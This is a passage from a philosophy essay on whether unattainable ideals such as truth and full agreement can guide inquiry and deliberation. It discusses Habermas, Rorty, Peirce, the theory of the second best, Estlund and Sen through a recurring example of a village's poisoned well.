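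Habermas denied that this was only a regulative principle. He thought that people who argue seriously must suppose that the conditions are met, even when they are not. His claim is closer to what Kant says about freedom, which we have to presuppose when we decide what to do. But Habermas's claim is too strong. A barrister can argue seriously before a judge she knows to be biased, as long as she thinks a good argument has some chance of moving him.

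### What Habermas gave up

The villagers could all be wrong, however fair their discussion. If they had met in 1700, they might all have spoken freely and still agreed that bad air caused the illness. Habermas could also require ideal participants to have all the relevant evidence, but the American philosopher Donald Davidson saw a difficulty in any such proposal. Either the ideal conditions still leave room for error, so that agreement under them is not the same as truth, or they rule out all error and have no connection to what people can do.

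Partly in response to criticism from Albrecht Wellmer and Cristina Lafont, Habermas gave up this account of truth in the 1990s. In *Truth and Justification* (1999), he held that we ought to agree on a statement because it is true, and that our agreement would not make it true. In everyday life, people treat many beliefs simply as true, as the villagers did whenever they drew water. When something goes wrong, people begin to doubt and argue, and once they have settled the matter they act on their beliefs again. Discussion is still their only way of testing a doubtful belief. In Kant's terms, Habermas had used ideal agreement constitutively, to say what truth is, and now used it only to regulate how people justify their claims.

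Habermas did not make the same change in ethics. Testing the water can show that the chemist is wrong to say it contains chromium. Habermas thought there was no independent object like the water to check a moral claim against, so a villager's claim that the owner ought to pay for a new well is right if everyone affected could accept it in an ideal discussion. The difficulty about error therefore returns, since people may agree on an unjust rule because nobody has thought of its worst effects.

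Italia, in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Habermas' Pragmatic Realism*, finds problems in the later account of truth too and proposes treating objectivity as a matter of degree. This suits the chemist, because a result that several laboratories obtain by different methods depends less on any one observer than a single reading does. But we can grade how well a claim has been tested more easily than how near it is to the truth.

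### Would perfect communication leave anything to say?

Wellmer raised a further objection to Apel and Habermas in the 1980s. In a community where everyone fully understood everyone else, nobody would disagree, and there would be no reason to speak. People talk because they see things from different positions and can put old words to new uses. If we tried to bring about the ideal community, Wellmer argued, we would be trying to abolish the conditions that make communication possible.

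This is a serious objection to Apel's ideal, which includes perfect understanding. It has much less force against Habermas's conditions, which are about who may speak and under what pressure. If the tannery workers no longer feared dismissal, the villagers would probably disagree more, because people who had kept quiet would join in. So we can want everyone to be free to object without wanting objections to end.

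But even the fairer conditions would be impossible to meet in full. If 500 villagers each spoke for ten minutes, the meeting would last more than 83 hours before anyone had replied. The villagers have to limit the discussion because their children need water, but they cannot work out from the ideal speech situation how much to limit it, because its participants have unlimited time.

### A target nobody can see

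The American philosopher of science Larry Laudan raised a more general objection in *Science and Values* (1984). He thought that being rational means choosing suitable means to one's ends, and that it is irrational to adopt an end if we could not recognise that we had achieved it. Cíntora's *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims* sets out three ways in which Laudan thinks a goal can be utopian: we may know that it is impossible, be unable to say clearly what it is, or have no way of telling when we have achieved it. Truth is utopian in the third way. The chemist knows exactly what it would be for the tannery to have poisoned the well, but she can judge whether it did only by her evidence, which may mislead her.

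Cíntora replies that people admire those who pursue impossible ideals, such as Socrates, who stayed to face execution for the sake of an integrity that nobody fully achieves. This shows that such people are admirable, not that they are rational. Cíntora's better argument is that we can approach an ideal by ruling out what it is not. If the chemist tests the water reliably and finds no arsenic, she has ruled out arsenic without knowing what did cause the illness. This would clearly bring her closer to the cause if there were only five possibilities, but it may not if the possibilities are unlimited, though she has still avoided one mistake. Cíntora (2006), in *Are Impossible Goals Rational?*, accordingly defends impossible goals only if we can approach them without a known limit.

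Richard Rorty, another American pragmatist, argued in *Is Truth a Goal of Inquiry?* (1995) that seeking truth adds nothing to seeking justification. If I doubt one of my beliefs, all I can do is look for further reasons for and against it. If the head of the inquiry told the chemist not only to justify her conclusion but also to make sure it was true, she would go back to the same tests. Davidson agreed that truth is not a goal, since it is "neither visible as a target, nor recognizable when achieved". But he thought we need the concept of truth to understand what it is to believe or mean anything.

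Olsson (2015), in *Engel vs. Rorty on Truth*, answers Rorty with a theory of goals from management science. On this theory, a goal works if adopting it makes us more likely to achieve it, or at least to get closer to it. Sweden's transport policy aims at a future in which nobody dies or is seriously injured on the roads. That future may never come, but the goal can still inspire people to build safer roads. Likewise, a coach may get more from a team by telling it to beat everyone than by requiring a certain number of wins and goals scored. Because visionary goals tend to motivate and precise ones tend to guide, Olsson suggests combining them, with truth as the inspiring goal and justification as the more precise one through which we pursue it.

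Olsson's explanation of why truth is worth keeping as a goal depends on how people happen to feel, and Rorty could say that the hope of convincing ever wider audiences is just as inspiring. One of Olsson's own examples suggests a stronger reply. A device for detecting a pollutant sometimes fails, and its user cannot tell a correct reading from a failure. She therefore cannot tell whether she has merely used the device or has also found out whether the air is clean. Olsson thinks that finding out is the more inspiring goal. It would also change what she does, since someone who only wanted to use the device would have no reason to check it against a sample she knew to be polluted.

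The philosopher Huw Price makes a similar point about disagreement in "Truth as Convenient Friction", a paper he recalls presenting at a workshop with Rorty in 1999 (Price 2026). Suppose the chemist says that the tannery poisoned the well, and its owner, who has seen other documents, says that it did not. Each may be justified by the evidence they have. If speakers aimed only at justification, neither would have to care what the other thought. Because we treat truth as a norm, we assume that one of them is mistaken, which gives them a reason to compare evidence. Price therefore meets Rorty's demand for a practical difference between truth and justification. He does not show that truth is a target in Davidson's sense, since the chemist and the owner still cannot see it and have only a rule for what to do when they disagree.

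### When differences get smaller

Peirce relied on a sign that we can observe, that results move closer together. The later history of his own example, the speed of light, shows that this sign can mislead. By the early 1940s, measurements agreed so well that the physicist Raymond Birge gave the speed as 299,776 kilometres per second, with an error of about 4. The accepted value is now about 299,792, which differs from Birge's by four times his stated error. Louis Essen found the mistake soon after the war by measuring microwaves in a metal cylinder, a method with different sources of error.

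Smaller differences do not show that opinions are settling. An example from arithmetic, not taken from any of these philosophers, illustrates this. Suppose that two groups of researchers raise an estimate every year, the first by 1/n in year n and the second by 1/n². Both groups make smaller changes every year, and in year 1,000 the first group changes its estimate by only a thousandth. Yet the first group's estimate will grow without limit, while the second group's will approach a fixed value.

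The second group's estimate approaches a limit of about 1.645 and never passes it. The first group's estimate is about 7.49 after 1,000 years and 14.39 after a million, and it has no limit. The sum of 1/3 and 1/4 is more than 1/2, and so is the sum of the four terms from 1/5 to 1/8, the sum of the next eight, and so on. The estimate will therefore eventually pass any number we choose, though it will take about 10⁴³ years to pass 100.

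Shrinking yearly changes alone do not show which group is settling on an answer. A mathematician can tell because the formula gives every future term, but nobody has a formula for what scientists will think. Even an estimate that settles, as the second group's does, may settle on a wrong answer.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine objected that Peirce's talk of theories approaching a limit depends on the notion of "nearer than", which is defined for numbers but not for theories. We have no scale, for example, for measuring how far the germ theory of disease is from the whole truth.

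### When a step nearer makes things worse

Even where we can say that one situation resembles the ideal more than another, it may not be better. An ideally efficient market, for example, has to meet several conditions. In their 1956 theory of the second best, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one of these conditions cannot be met, it is in general no longer best to meet the others, and meeting more of them may leave people worse off.

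For example, an ideal market contains no monopolies, and every firm in it pays for the pollution it causes. Suppose a region has only one tannery, and it pays nothing for the waste it puts into the river. To keep prices high, it makes less leather than competing firms would. If the government breaks it up, the market comes closer to the ideal in one respect, but the new firms make more leather and put more waste into the river.

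The American philosopher David Estlund describes a "fallacy of approximation", the assumption that if a whole arrangement is best, having more of its parts is always better. A patient whose doctor prescribes two pills should not conclude that one is better than none, because the second may prevent the first from damaging her liver.

Estlund also applies this reasoning to political discussion in *Democratic Authority* (2008). In an ideal discussion, nobody would shout or disrupt. But suppose the tannery's lawyers control the agenda at the village meeting, and the families of the sick can be heard only by interrupting. If the chairman enforces good manners and changes nothing else, the meeting will look more like the ideal, but the families will have lost their only means of being heard. Estlund argues that where power has distorted a discussion, protest that would be out of place in an ideal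 one may help to correct the distortion.

In *Utopian Goals*, Edvardsson Björnberg (2008) considers four objections to pursuing goals that we cannot attain, and cautiously defends pursuing them. The caution is right, because the theory of the second best implies that we have to find out what a change does, and cannot approve it merely because it brings us nearer to the ideal in one respect. The theory does not imply that every partial improvement does harm, and protecting the workers from dismissal would very probably make the meeting fairer.

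### Comparing what we have

If we cannot measure how far we are from truth or full agreement, and cannot safely imitate them one feature at a time, we need rules for deciding which of two available options is better. The chemist can prefer an explanation that accounts for everything its rival does and also for something its rival gets wrong. She can trust a result more if a method with different sources of error confirms it. The villagers can reopen a decision when someone it affects raises an objection nobody had considered, and they can vote in secret if the workers fear the owner. They can test this last rule by comparing the result with that of a show of hands.

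Such rules are local because each compares two things we can examine, neither of which is the ideal. The Indian economist Amartya Sen makes a similar point in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He thinks we can recognise that one arrangement is more just than another without a theory of the perfectly just society, as we can find out which of two mountains is higher without knowing that Everest is the highest in the world.

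We should still keep the idea because many local rules apply only after a problem has appeared. A rule for dealing with objections does nothing if nobody objects. If the chemist wants the truth and not just her committee's approval, she will ask which test could still prove her wrong, even when the committee is fully satisfied with her report. Villagers who want an agreement that everyone affected could accept will ask who was absent, and may find that the people downstream, who drink from the same river, never heard about the meeting.

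The idea prompts them to look for what is missing, but it should not determine everything they do. They can close the well tonight on the evidence they have, even though the discussion is unfinished, and meet again next month with the people downstream.
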